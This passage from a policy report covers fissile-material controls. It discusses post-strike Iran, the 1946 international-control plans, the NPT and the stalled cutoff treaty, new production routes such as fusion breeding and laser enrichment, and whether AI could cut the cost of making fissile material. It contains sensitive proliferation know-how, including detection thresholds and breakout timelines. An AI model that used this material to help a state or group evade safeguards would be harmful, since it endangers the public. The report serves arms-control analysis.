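The strikes on Iran destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants that Iran had taken about two decades to build, and there is no public evidence that it has made any HEU since. Supporters of the attacks can fairly say that in late 2026 Iran had no bomb and much less capacity to make new fissile material.

Bombs are much less useful against material that already exists. Iran's entire stock of 60% enriched uranium weighs less than half a tonne, so Iran could move it by road and store it almost anywhere. Osirak and al-Kibar had not yet made any plutonium when Israel attacked them, but Iran had been enriching uranium for nineteen years by the time it was attacked. Attacking a reactor before it has ever run can keep a state from obtaining fissile material, whereas a state with a stock of HEU has already overcome most of that barrier.

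Iran also still has the skills to rebuild. Israel killed some of its leading scientists, but the country has trained many others to make and run centrifuges, so a second plant should take less time to build than the first. Nobody outside Iran knows how many finished centrifuges or spare parts it has in storage, because inspectors became unable to monitor the workshops four years before the war.

Iran's motive for building a weapon may also have grown, as Bunn argues, though there is no public proof that it has decided to build one. After the attack on Osirak, Iraq tried for ten years to build a weapon and failed. Iran starts with far more material and experience, but hostile intelligence agencies watch it much more closely and have shown they can reach its scientists.

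Losing inspections makes it harder to verify a later agreement or plan another strike. Even a cooperative Iran would find it difficult to prove that it had handed over all its uranium, because inspectors could not easily distinguish material scattered or buried by the bombing from material that had been removed. Even after South Africa opened its records, an uncertainty of about one bomb's worth of material remained. In June 2025 the IAEA knew the size of Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium to within about 8 kg, but a government planning another strike would now have to find that stock first.

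## Agreements to control or end production, from 1946 to today

In 1946 American officials proposed that an international authority, rather than national governments, should own and run the plants that produce fissile material. The plan failed within a year. Governments later settled for keeping their own plants and having international inspectors monitor them, an arrangement that the 1946 planners had considered and rejected.

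### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for talks on atomic energy at the United Nations. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants, who finished in about seven weeks. David Lilienthal, the head of a government-owned power company, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was its only nuclear physicist.

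Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, expected the American monopoly to disappear within five to twenty years whatever the United States did. Scientists everywhere already knew the main principles, so secrecy offered no lasting protection. Acheson's committee estimated that the information the United States would have to reveal in the first talks might save another industrial country at most one year of a five-year effort.

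The consultants started from the obvious remedy, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, and unanimously rejected it.

- Work for power and work for bombs are the same most of the way, so inspectors at a national plant would have to judge what its owners intended.
- Inspection would be very intrusive. One diffusion plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Governments would also have to let foreigners keep track of their scientists.
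- Able people would not want a career in policing. Inspectors who did no research would fall behind, and could not look for a plant that used a method they had never heard of.
- Each government would suspect its rivals of cheating, and the suspicion would give it a reason to cheat first.

The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. It would also run all enrichment plants and all reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would study atomic explosives. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine or built an enrichment plant would be breaking the law, whatever the stated purpose, so inspectors would no longer have to prove intent.

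The plan depended on fissile material being hard to produce. The consultants thought that uranium was indispensable, that rich deposits occurred only in special geological conditions, and that nobody could hide the vast effort needed to get from mine to bomb. They expected to need large-scale inspection only for raw materials. They thought enrichment plants like the huge ones at Oak Ridge would probably always be bulky and power-hungry, but warned that this was "not a law of nature". The centrifuge justified the warning. Banning small centrifuge plants would not make them easier to find, and ore turned out to be far more common than people in Washington believed. A ban on national enrichment would still have removed the civilian excuse for buying parts and training engineers.

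The consultants also considered what would happen if a government seized an Authority plant on its territory. The Authority could defend its plants with no more than a token guard, so it would spread them and its stocks among several countries, allowing others to respond to a seizure by taking over those on their own soil. Countries without a plant would have to rely on friendly countries. Seizure would give everyone a clear warning and give the aggressor no great lead. But the Authority would have been building enrichment plants and plutonium reactors in countries that had none, giving those countries a form of nuclear latency.

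### Safe activities and "denatured" material

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped to obtain the raw material, make fissile material from it, or turn the fissile material into a weapon. Everything else could stay in national or private hands under licence. Their list of safe activities began with using radioactive tracers in medicine and research and operating small research reactors.

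The Acheson-Lilienthal Report was less certain about power reactors, but judged them safe under light supervision if they burned "denatured" fuel. To denature uranium-235 or plutonium, the Authority would mix it with another isotope of the same element that made it unsuitable for explosives but still usable as fuel. A government that seized the fuel of one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it. Safe reactors would depend for fuel on dangerous ones run by the Authority, which would therefore generate about half of all nuclear power.

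Time magazine called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report. Groves then assembled twelve leading figures from the Manhattan Project, including Oppenheimer, to assess how much safety it offered. In a statement released by the State Department (1946) on 9 April, they said that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety and that in some cases it would only weaken the explosion. To reverse it, a state would need separation plants like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. Building them and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years. If the plants already existed, the processing would take only some months.

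Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, go further and call denaturing technically impossible. The dispute over reactor-grade material shows that this is right for most plutonium, but the claim is too strong for uranium. Diluting uranium-235 with uranium-238 produces LEU, and ordinary reactor fuel made from it cannot cause a nuclear explosion. The weakness of this method is that the uranium can be enriched again, and centrifuges have greatly shortened the time that takes.

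### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Authority but made two main changes, which he set out in his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

Baruch's more important demand was "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto in the Security Council to protect them. He reasoned that a government that seized an Authority plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left too little time for long debates. He also asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, a looser requirement than the consultants', who had insisted that the Authority own or lease the ore. Zaidi and Dafoe say that he shifted mining and refining to private industry, though under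 the terms of his speech the form of control would depend on the deposit.

Acheson and the commentator Walter Lippmann thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless, because the only real penalty for a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and no veto could prevent that. They were right about great powers, but a veto could matter a good deal if the violator were a smaller country with a great power as its friend.

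The order of the steps was a more serious problem. The United States would give up its bombs only when the system was working, but the Authority would start by surveying every country's uranium. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its ore and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the survey as Baruch's idea, but the consultants had already put raw materials first, and had pointed out that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed halfway.

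Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet reply on 19 June. He proposed reversing the order, so that governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Only the United States had any at the time. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

The Soviet Union later allowed for inspection. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a scientific adviser warned in October that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. At the end of December, the commission endorsed Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not advance because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

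Neither government was likely to accept the other's terms. The United States was demobilising its army and relied on the bomb to balance Soviet troops in Europe, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. They add that, even with goodwill, any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets.

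### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty reversed the scheme

In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed leaving atomic plants in national hands, with periodic international inspection. Western governments called this inadequate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 adopted much the same arrangement for states without nuclear weapons. By then, five countries had the bomb and Atoms for Peace had spread reactors around the world, so it was too late to put all atomic plants under one owner.

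| Activity | Under the 1946 report | Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | Authority only | National or private, with little inspection |
| Enrichment | Authority only | National or private, inspected |
| Making and separating plutonium | Authority only | National or private, inspected |
| Power reactors | National under licence, if the fuel is denatured | National or private, inspected |
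| Making weapons | Forbidden to every nation | Forbidden to all but five |

The entries on inspection apply only to members without nuclear weapons.

The consultants had written that the chances of safety were "hopeless" if nations carried on dangerous activities themselves. This prediction was too pessimistic. Eight decades later, only nine states have nuclear weapons, though inspection is just part of the reason.

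The consultants were right, however, that inspectors would struggle to judge intentions. Governments have argued for more than twenty years about what Iran's enrichment is for. Under the 1946 plan, Iran's first centrifuge plant would have been illegal whatever its purpose.

Some later agreements restored part of that clarity for individual countries. In 1992 North and South Korea jointly renounced enrichment and reprocessing, a promise that North Korea broke. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched material for fifteen years, and to operate no more than about 5,000 centrifuges for ten years. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough HEU for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Because the limits were fixed numbers, inspectors could identify a violation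 without knowing its purpose. Iran kept to the main limits until 2019, the year after the United States left the agreement.

### A treaty to stop production for weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not stop the five recognised nuclear powers from making more fissile material for weapons, and it does not bind India, Pakistan or Israel. The proposed Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty would fill that gap. The United States suggested a halt in the 1950s, when it was far ahead, and the Soviet Union refused. After the Cold War both had more material than they could use. In September 1993 President Clinton called for a worldwide ban, and in December the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to seek a "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable treaty".

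The task went to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has 65 members and decides by consensus. Its members could not agree on whether the treaty should cover existing material. In March 1995 the Canadian diplomat Gerald Shannon found a compromise. His mandate repeated the General Assembly's wording, which mentioned only production, but his accompanying report allowed any country to raise the issue of existing stocks during the talks. The Shannon mandate postponed the dispute, and serious negotiations have never begun.

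| Period | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| 1995–98 | India and other non-aligned countries also wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament |
| August–September 1998 | None: a committee met for a few weeks, until the annual session ended |
| 1999–2003 | China wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, which the United States refused |
| 2004–09 | The United States said that effective verification was impossible |
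| Since 2009 | Pakistan will not negotiate without a commitment to cover existing stocks |

Pakistan is now the main obstacle to talks on a fissile material cutoff treaty, but for the first fourteen years other countries did as much to hold them up. In May 2009 the Conference on Disarmament, including Pakistan, adopted a work programme that included negotiations on the treaty. Pakistan then blocked the decisions needed to carry out the programme.

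#### Pakistan's objection

Pakistan argues that a ban that covers only new production would freeze India's advantage. It also objects to India's 2008 exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, because India can now import uranium for power stations and save its own for weapons.

Whether India has an advantage over Pakistan depends on what counts as weapon material. The international panel estimates that Pakistan has about 270 significant quantities of HEU and plutonium for weapons, while India has set aside fewer than 90, all plutonium. But India has separated about 11 more tonnes of plutonium, mostly reactor-grade and officially meant for breeder reactors, which would add about 1,400 significant quantities. Pakistan's fear is reasonable if India could use that plutonium in a crisis, as American weapon designers think a state could. The fear also suits Pakistan, which can produce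 more material each year the deadlock lasts.

Other countries share part of Pakistan's view. When the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on the treaty in 2025, Cuba abstained because it considered a ban on production alone insufficient, according to a United Nations transcript.

Supporters of a cutoff treaty could take it out of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Supporters of the nuclear test ban did this in 1996, after India blocked that treaty in the conference, and the UN General Assembly adopted the text. But the test ban has still not entered into force, and a cutoff treaty without India and Pakistan would leave out two of the countries where it would matter most.

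### The verification problem

Inspectors already know how to check civilian enrichment and reprocessing plants. Under a cutoff treaty, they would also have to check plants in countries that have made tonnes of weapon material. Dust from past production covers the inside of many old plants, so finding highly enriched uranium on a cloth used to wipe surfaces there would prove little unless a laboratory could show that the uranium was made after the treaty took effect.

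Secret plants would be as hard to find as they are now, and a state with nuclear weapons would have experienced staff to run them. Inspectors could not detect cheating by checking stocks either, because outsiders do not know their size accurately. The estimate for Russia's HEU alone is uncertain by more than 4,000 significant quantities. Including existing stocks in an agreement would therefore help verification, but governments would have to reveal how much weapon material they have.

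Submarines create another difficulty. The American, British, Russian and Indian navies use HEU as reactor fuel, and most versions of the treaty would let them keep making it. Navies keep their fuel designs secret, so inspectors would be unable to track the material at the point where a government could divert it.

Because of such problems, the Bush administration concluded in 2004 that the treaty could not be verified, and in 2006 it proposed one without international inspection. The Obama administration reversed this position in 2009. Verification cannot be perfect, but the large powers have little reason to cheat on a small scale, since material for a few more bombs would hardly change their arsenals. A secret plant would matter more in a country with a few dozen warheads.

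### Who still produces

The table shows which countries make fissile material for weapons and where they have stood on the treaty.

| Country | Production for weapons | Position on a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Ended: HEU in 1964, plutonium in 1988 | Future production only |
| Russia | Ended: HEU in the late 1980s, plutonium in 1994 | Future production only |
| United Kingdom | Announced in 1995 that it had stopped | Future production only |
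| France | Announced in 1996 that it had stopped | Future production only |
| China | Apparently stopped around 1990, never officially confirmed | Supports talks in Geneva, opposes a moratorium |
| India | Continues, plutonium | Supports talks on future production, refuses to stop first |
| Pakistan | Continues, HEU and plutonium | Wants existing stocks covered |
| Israel | Probably continues, plutonium | Sceptical |
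| North Korea | Continues, HEU and plutonium | No commitment |

China is the most important uncertainty. Its arsenal is growing, and the US Defense Department suspects that China intends to use new fast reactors, officially built to generate electricity, to make plutonium for weapons. China's refusal to declare a moratorium is consistent with that suspicion but does not prove it.

### The talks in 2026

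The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026 did not advance efforts to end fissile material production. An early draft of its final document mentioned moratoriums on production and the dismantling or conversion of production plants. According to the United Nations, negotiators had removed or weakened both passages by the last draft. At the previous conference, in 2022, China had objected to a call for a moratorium.

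The review conference in May failed to agree on even the weaker draft. The United States blamed Iran, while the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) pointed to references to Iran's programme that the United States had insisted on including. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blamed the five nuclear powers for resisting serious discussion of disarmament. Agreement would have added political pressure for a cutoff but would not have bound states outside the treaty. The next review conference is due in 2031.

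In August Pakistan took over the presidency of the Conference on Disarmament for the last part of its 2026 session, according to Pakistan Link's *Pakistan Assumes Presidency of UN Disarmament Conference* (2026). The post rotates and carries little power, and the consensus rule would let Pakistan block talks even if it did not hold the post. In October Pakistan repeated its complaint about "discriminatory" exemptions in nuclear trade and accused India of building up its arsenal, as Sputnik Arabic's *باكستان تحذر من تقويض نظام عدم الانتشار النووي وتتهم الهند بتعزيز ترسانتها* (2026) reported.

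Some governments are still pursuing the treaty. In 2024, Japan launched a group of supporters that included the United States, Britain and France. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative is a group of twelve countries without nuclear weapons, including Japan, Germany and Nigeria. Its *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* lists a paper on the treaty among the group's contributions to the latest review cycle.

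### What a cutoff would change

A production cutoff would hardly limit the Russian and US arsenals. Together the two countries have about 37,000 significant quantities of HEU in weapons or available for weapons, so they could build thousands more warheads without producing any new material.

If China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined a production cutoff and complied, it would limit them much more than the other nuclear-armed states. China has the smallest stock of weapon material among the five recognised powers. Even so, a cutoff would limit material and not directly warheads, since a government could use its stock more sparingly or take material from old weapons. In South Asia, a cutoff would also stop the growth of stocks that thieves might target.

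The treaty would leave other countries' latent ability to build nuclear weapons largely unchanged, because members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons already follow equivalent rules. Japan could keep its plutonium, and Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands could keep enriching uranium for fuel. The main benefit would be indirect, because the nuclear powers would find it easier to demand strict inspection elsewhere if inspectors also visited their own plants.

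To reduce latency itself, governments would have to return to something like the 1946 plan and share ownership of the plants. Urenco is a partial example. None of its three founding governments could easily turn a plant to military use without the others noticing, but joint ownership did not prevent Khan's theft.

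## Fusion plants, laser enrichment and other new routes

Another technology could weaken the material barrier, as the centrifuge did, if it made production cheaper, smaller or harder to detect. The table rates five candidates, and the ratings are judgements.

| Route | Cheaper? | Smaller? | Harder to see? | How near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion plants | No | No | Only inside a declared plant that nobody inspects | Companies plan commercial plants for the 2030s |
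| Laser enrichment | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly, but centrifuges are already hard to see | First commercial output planned for 2030 |
| 3D-printed parts | Unclear | No | Yes, if a state buys fewer parts abroad | Printers are on sale; no known use in a weapons programme |
| Fuel enriched to just under 20% | Yes, for a state that already holds it | Yes, because little enrichment work remains | Somewhat | Governments are funding plants now |
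| Accelerators | No | No | No | Research quantities only |

### Fusion as a source of neutrons

A fusion plant would release energy by joining light atoms, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. In normal operation it would contain no plutonium and at most traces of uranium or thorium. But the reaction releases fast neutrons, so an operator could add uranium to make plutonium, or thorium to make uranium-233, as in a fission reactor. The operator would then have to separate the plutonium or uranium-233.

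In *Proliferation Risks of Magnetic Fusion Energy*, Glaser and Goldston (2012) examined three ways a state might use fusion to make fissile material. The first is to build a small fusion device in secret, which they did not find credible. The compact design they considered would draw about 40 megawatts from the grid and make less than half a significant quantity a year. A simple centrifuge plant can make a full significant quantity a year with less than half a megawatt, so fusion would need at least 180 times as much electricity for the same amount. The device would also need a large power line and cooling system, and it would leak traces of tritium that instruments could detect tens of kilometres away.

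In the second scenario, the owner of a declared fusion plant secretly adds uranium or thorium. Inspectors would only need to check whether either material is present, because the plant should contain neither. Reprocessing plants are much harder to check. A 1% measurement error at a plant that serves 40 reactors amounts to about 80 kg of plutonium a year, or ten significant quantities.

The third scenario is breakout, in which a state abandons its commitments and produces material openly. Glaser and Goldston estimated that the first significant quantity would take one to two months, most of it spent altering and restarting the plant. Other governments could use that time to disable the plant's power supply or cooling without spreading radioactive material. A state that breaks out with a reprocessing plant may have separated plutonium on the first day.

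This comparison favours fusion, but two months is not long. The IAEA's board waited more than a year before it reported Iran to the Security Council in 2026. The figure is also a rough estimate for a kind of plant that nobody had built. Glaser said in *Fusion presents low proliferation risk, experts conclude* (2012) that the reassuring result assumed IAEA safeguards at both fusion and fission plants.

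### Whether antineutrinos would reveal misuse

If inspectors had access to a fusion plant, they might be able to monitor it without opening it. Some of the uranium hidden inside would turn into plutonium, and some would split. The fragments of the split atoms emit antineutrinos, particles that pass through any practical shielding. *Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors* (Glaser, Goldston and Huber, 2025) simulates a large plant that secretly makes about 8 kg of plutonium a month. In the simulation, a one-tonne detector 25 metres away would pick up a clear signal within 30 days.

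Slower production would be harder to detect. For one of the two plant designs studied, the detector would still be very likely to reveal production of a single significant quantity spread over a year. The other design emits more antineutrinos in normal operation, which makes such production harder to detect.

These results are calculated using an estimate of the antineutrinos from uranium-238 split by neutrons as fast as those from fusion, which nobody has measured. A moderate error in that estimate would probably not matter in the 8 kg case, where the signal is strong, but it could matter for slower production. The detector would have to be on the site, so it could support an inspection agreement but not replace one.

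### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of how much fissile material a fusion plant could make range from a few kilograms a year to tens of kilograms a week. *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding* (Ball, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) models a compact power plant and finds that it could make a significant quantity in less than six months at full power. *Yinsen* (Cohen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small reactor for ships and remote sites, which would make 1.4 to 3.7 kg in a year at full power and would need about 2.2 such years to make a significant quantity.

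| Study | Fusion power, megawatts | Fissile material per year at full power | The same per 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaser and colleagues, 2025 | 1,500 | About 100 kg | About 7 kg |
| Ball and colleagues, 2024 | 500 | More than 16 kg | More than 3 kg |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2026 | 185 | 1.4 to 3.7 kg | 0.8 to 2 kg |

Size explains much of the difference. The largest plant has eight times the power of the smallest and at least 26 times the output. The rest comes from differences in design and in how much uranium or thorium the operator is assumed to add. Glaser and colleagues deliberately assumed a small amount, because that would make detection harder, and write that a large plant could in principle make tens of kilograms of fissile material a week.

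The studies also measure time differently. The one to two months in the 2012 study is mostly time spent altering the plant, while the other two studies count only time at full power. The ship reactor's designers expect it to average 40% of full power over its life, so 2.2 full-power years would take more than five calendar years. Cohen and colleagues argue that this would be conspicuous. The lead authors work for Maritime Fusion, the company developing the reactor, so they have an interest in a low figure. Their result is still plausible for such a small reactor, but it is weak evidence about large power plants.

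### Who would inspect a fusion plant

Existing rules treat fusion mainly as a matter of radiation safety. In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion machines under its rules for radioactive by-products rather than as nuclear reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations* (2026). Tennessee adopted its own framework in June 2026 and had licensed a company by September, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026).

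IAEA safeguards apply to nuclear material, and a normal fusion plant has none to declare. In *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants*, Hua, Desai and colleagues (2022) conclude that such plants fall outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty's controls. The lists that exporters use to decide which equipment needs safeguards explicitly exclude fusion reactors. The researchers, two of whom worked for the fusion company Helion, think fusion plants should remain excluded. They argue that amending the treaty is probably impossible, that a state would have to change a plant substantially to misuse it, and that export controls on dual-use goods are a better tool.

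Goldston and Glaser, in *Safeguard Requirements for Fusion Power Plants*, conclude instead that fusion plants need inspection. Both sides consider the risk from a plant used as designed to be low, but they disagree about whether anyone needs to check that the owner has not changed it. On that point Goldston and Glaser have the better case, because export controls act mainly at the time of sale and a plant may run for decades afterwards.

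A treaty member without nuclear weapons must already declare its uranium and thorium wherever it uses them, so hiding some in a fusion plant would break its safeguards agreement. But inspectors have no routine reason to visit a plant that reports no nuclear material. Englert (2025), in *Fusion and Nonproliferation*, says the present system is centred on material and not fully suited to fusion. Hammoud and Khan (2026), in *A new look at non-proliferation for fusion energy*, say that no British regulator is responsible for preventing misuse of fusion technology. They want the government to set up an expert group before companies settle their designs.

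Hammoud and Khan also worry about tritium, which can increase a weapon's yield and which the treaty does not cover. Tritium could help a state that already has nuclear weapons, but a state without them would still need fissile material, which tritium cannot replace.

Some proposed fusion plants would hold nuclear material on purpose. *Scalable production of nuclear battery alpha emitters using fusion neutrons* (2026) describes plants that would make material for long-lived batteries and would contain tonnes of uranium or heavier elements. The paper acknowledges a proliferation risk and points out that the IAEA could apply full safeguards. Glaser and Goldston found that hybrid plants, which combine fusion with fission, inherit the main risks of fission with reprocessing.

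For a state that wants a bomb soon, fusion has no advantage over a small reactor or centrifuge plant, either of which would be cheaper. Fusion could become a proliferation risk later if countries without fission reactors buy large fusion plants that nobody inspects.

### The dispute over laser enrichment

Laser enrichment is much closer to commercial use. Lasers tuned to a precise wavelength give energy to atoms or molecules that contain one uranium isotope, which changes their behaviour enough for a plant to separate them. This selectivity may let each pass separate more than a centrifuge does, so a plant might need fewer machines, less space and less electricity.

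Those advantages worry non-proliferation specialists. In 2010 the American Physical Society asked the NRC to assess proliferation risks before it licensed any new enrichment or reprocessing plant. The NRC refused in 2013 because it considered its existing rules sufficient. Critics feared that a commercial success would encourage other countries to copy the method, and that a secret laser plant would be even harder to find than a centrifuge plant. Supporters replied that the technology was difficult and that the US government kept the key details secret.

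Small laser enrichment experiments are easy to hide, but no state is known to have made a significant quantity of HEU with lasers. In 2000 South Korean scientists used lasers to enrich about a fifth of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77%. The IAEA learned of this only in 2004, when South Korea declared it after accepting the Additional Protocol. Iran also ran a secret laser programme with imported equipment, but had enriched only milligrams by 2003. The United States spent heavily on one laser method before abandoning it in 1999.

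### The plant at Paducah

Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) plans to build a plant at Paducah, Kentucky, using a process developed by the Australian firm Silex. GLE completed its licence application in June 2025, and by then its test equipment had grown from laboratory scale to an industrial-sized separator, according to the NRC.

The NRC issued the licence on 30 November 2026, after a 16-month review. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the plant may perform up to 6 million SWU a year. It would re-enrich depleted uranium left over from earlier enrichment, raising some of it to the uranium-235 content of natural uranium and making reactor fuel with up to 8% uranium-235.

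The licence does not show that the technology works commercially. The NRC had already licensed the same company to build a laser plant in North Carolina in September 2012, and that licence ended in January 2021 with no plant built. The Paducah project would cost $1.76 billion, and the company aims to start production in 2030 but has not made a final investment decision (Mercer 2026, *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years*).

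If that sum buys the full licensed capacity, the plant would cost about $290 per SWU of annual capacity. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center put the cost of new enrichment plants at $1,000 or more per SWU. On these figures, a laser enrichment plant would be much cheaper to build, but the $290 is based on a plan for an unbuilt plant, and the company may install less capacity than the licence allows.

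The Paducah plant would add nothing to American weapons capability, but it could encourage proliferation by showing other countries that laser enrichment is worth pursuing and by training people who later work elsewhere, as happened with the centrifuge. Lasers would probably still change less than centrifuges did, because centrifuge plants are already small.

### Printed parts

Other new technologies would help with only part of the work. In *3-D Printing the Bomb?* (2015), Matthew Kroenig and Tristan Volpe warned that states might print controlled parts at home from digital files. Export controls and intelligence agencies rely heavily on detecting shipments, and a file is much harder to intercept than a physical cargo like the centrifuge parts found on the *BBC China*, a ship bound for Libya in 2003.

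No state is known to have 3D-printed the critical parts of a working centrifuge. Printers can make strong metal components, but a part that spins at very high speed must meet far stricter standards than most printed goods. A state would also need suitable metal powder, accurate finishing and testing, and people who can get the assembled machines working. Libya received finished centrifuges and still struggled to run them. Unless AI-run factories also supply the missing skill, the main danger of printing is that other governments would find it harder to notice a state's purchases.

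### Fuel enriched to just under 20%

Some advanced reactors need uranium enriched to just under 20%, and governments are paying for plants to make it. The US Department of Energy awarded $2.7 billion in enrichment orders in January 2026, including one for a plant that the company General Matter plans to build at Paducah, according to the WISE Uranium Project.

A stock of this fuel would save a state most of the enrichment work for a weapon. In the journal *Science* in 2024, Kemp, Edwin Lyman, the weapon designer Richard Garwin and two colleagues argued that a state could use such uranium in a weapon without enriching it further, and urged governments to consider an enrichment limit of 10% to 12%. They based their argument on calculations, and no state is known to have built such a weapon.

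The IAEA counts this fuel in the same way as ordinary reactor fuel. A tonne of it contains nearly 200 kg of uranium-235, which counts as fewer than three significant quantities of LEU. Under the rule for HEU, which applies from 20% enrichment, the same amount of uranium-235 would count as almost eight. Starting from this fuel clearly saves enrichment work, so governments could inspect it more often without settling the dispute about direct use.

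### Accelerators

Particle accelerators can also produce neutrons, by firing a beam at a heavy target. In 1941, physicists at Berkeley used a cyclotron to make minute amounts of plutonium, the first to be identified. In the early 1950s, the United States began building a huge accelerator at Livermore to produce plutonium because it feared a shortage of uranium ore. It dropped the project after prospectors found more ore in the United States.

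Kemp warned in 2005 that modern accelerators could give states another source of fissile material, but no state is known to have made a significant quantity this way. The neutron generators that companies and laboratories commonly buy are far too weak. Ball and colleagues put the output of these generators at no more than a billionth of a commercial fusion plant's. An accelerator powerful enough to make a significant quantity would be large and expensive and use a lot of electricity, and its owner would still need a plant to separate the product.

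## Whether AI could remove the material barrier

Lasers, fusion plants and accelerators could give a state new ways to make fissile material. Artificial intelligence (AI) could make existing methods easier, but a state would still need ore, a plant and electricity. The effect depends on how much of the work AI takes over. A chatbot that answers questions replaces a library or a consultant, while a system that built and ran factories would replace most of a production programme's workforce.

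### Adviser, engineer and operator

People who worry about AI and nuclear weapons often have different systems in mind. An AI adviser explains what is already in the published literature. An AI engineer works in software for hours or days at a time, doing calculations, writing programs and looking for faults in data. An AI operator would control robots and machine tools that build plants, make their parts and keep them running. The table gives judgements about which parts of the material barrier each could affect.

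| Part of the barrier | Adviser | Engineer | Operator of automated industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Lowers it somewhat | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| Skilled labour | Hardly any effect | Replaces some office staff, no hands-on workers | Replaces most workers |
| Equipment | No effect | Small effect | Large effect, if the factories can make the parts |
| Ore | No effect | No effect | Cheaper mining, but the same amount needed |
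| Power | No effect | Small savings at most | Cheaper supply, but about the same amount needed |
| Time | Saves little | Saves some in design and fault-finding | Saves much in construction, less in operation |
| Visibility | No effect | Little effect | Fewer workers and foreign purchases, same heat |

An AI adviser helps with weapon design, which was already the easiest part of building a nuclear weapon, as the Nth Country Experiment showed. Better design advice does not produce any HEU or plutonium.

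An AI engineer could matter more, because the difficulty of making fissile material now lies largely in tacit knowledge and management. Libya never got its centrifuges to enrich uranium, and a competent engineer on call might have found some of the faults sooner. But an AI could not have made Libya's leaders unpack the parts that inspectors later found still in boxes, and leaders who ignore their scientists may also ignore software. If Kemp is right that nearly all states could already build a simple centrifuge, AI has little technical difficulty left to remove, and would mainly affect states whose engineers or managers lack the necessary skill.

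Automated industry would affect nearly every part of the barrier. Outsiders have usually learned of centrifuge plants from people or purchases, and a state with automated factories would need fewer of both, though a reactor would still give off as much heat. The first states with such an industry would probably be rich, and most rich states can already produce fissile material. Poorer states would have to import the robots, which exporting governments can control more easily than software.

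### What the Manhattan Project's budget suggests

The Manhattan Project's accounts allow a rough comparison between what AI would have saved by doing the research for free and what it would have saved by making the production plants cheaper to build and run. Of the $1,889 million the project spent, $144 million (7.6%) went to Los Alamos and to research and development, while $1,605 million (85%) went to Oak Ridge, Hanford and the heavy-water plants. The table shows the savings in each case.

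| Change | Saving, $ million | Share of total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Free design and research | 144 | 7.6% |
| Plants cost a tenth less | 160 | 8.5% |
| Plants cost half as much | 802 | 42.5% |
| Plants cost a tenth as much | 1,444 | 76.5% |

Cutting the cost of the plants by 10% would have saved more money than eliminating the entire cost of research. The last row is speculative, but some people expect savings that large. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* includes a forecast that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. Nobody knows whether enrichment plants would also become that much cheaper.

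The Manhattan Project's figures exaggerate the contrast for a modern state. The Office of Technology Assessment's minimal programme costs $120 million to $300 million, about four-fifths of it for production. If designing and making the first weapons were free, the state would save at most $24 million to $60 million. Cutting production costs to a tenth would save $86 million to $216 million, which is still more, but less than four times as much rather than ten times.

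Budget shares can also understate the value of knowledge. An adviser who knew in advance which enrichment method would work could also have saved a good part of the money spent at Oak Ridge. A state starting today already knows which methods worked, but it can still waste a fortune through incompetence, as Iraq did. An AI engineer that prevented such mistakes would save far more than the research budget.

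### Expert opinion: efficiency, not accessibility

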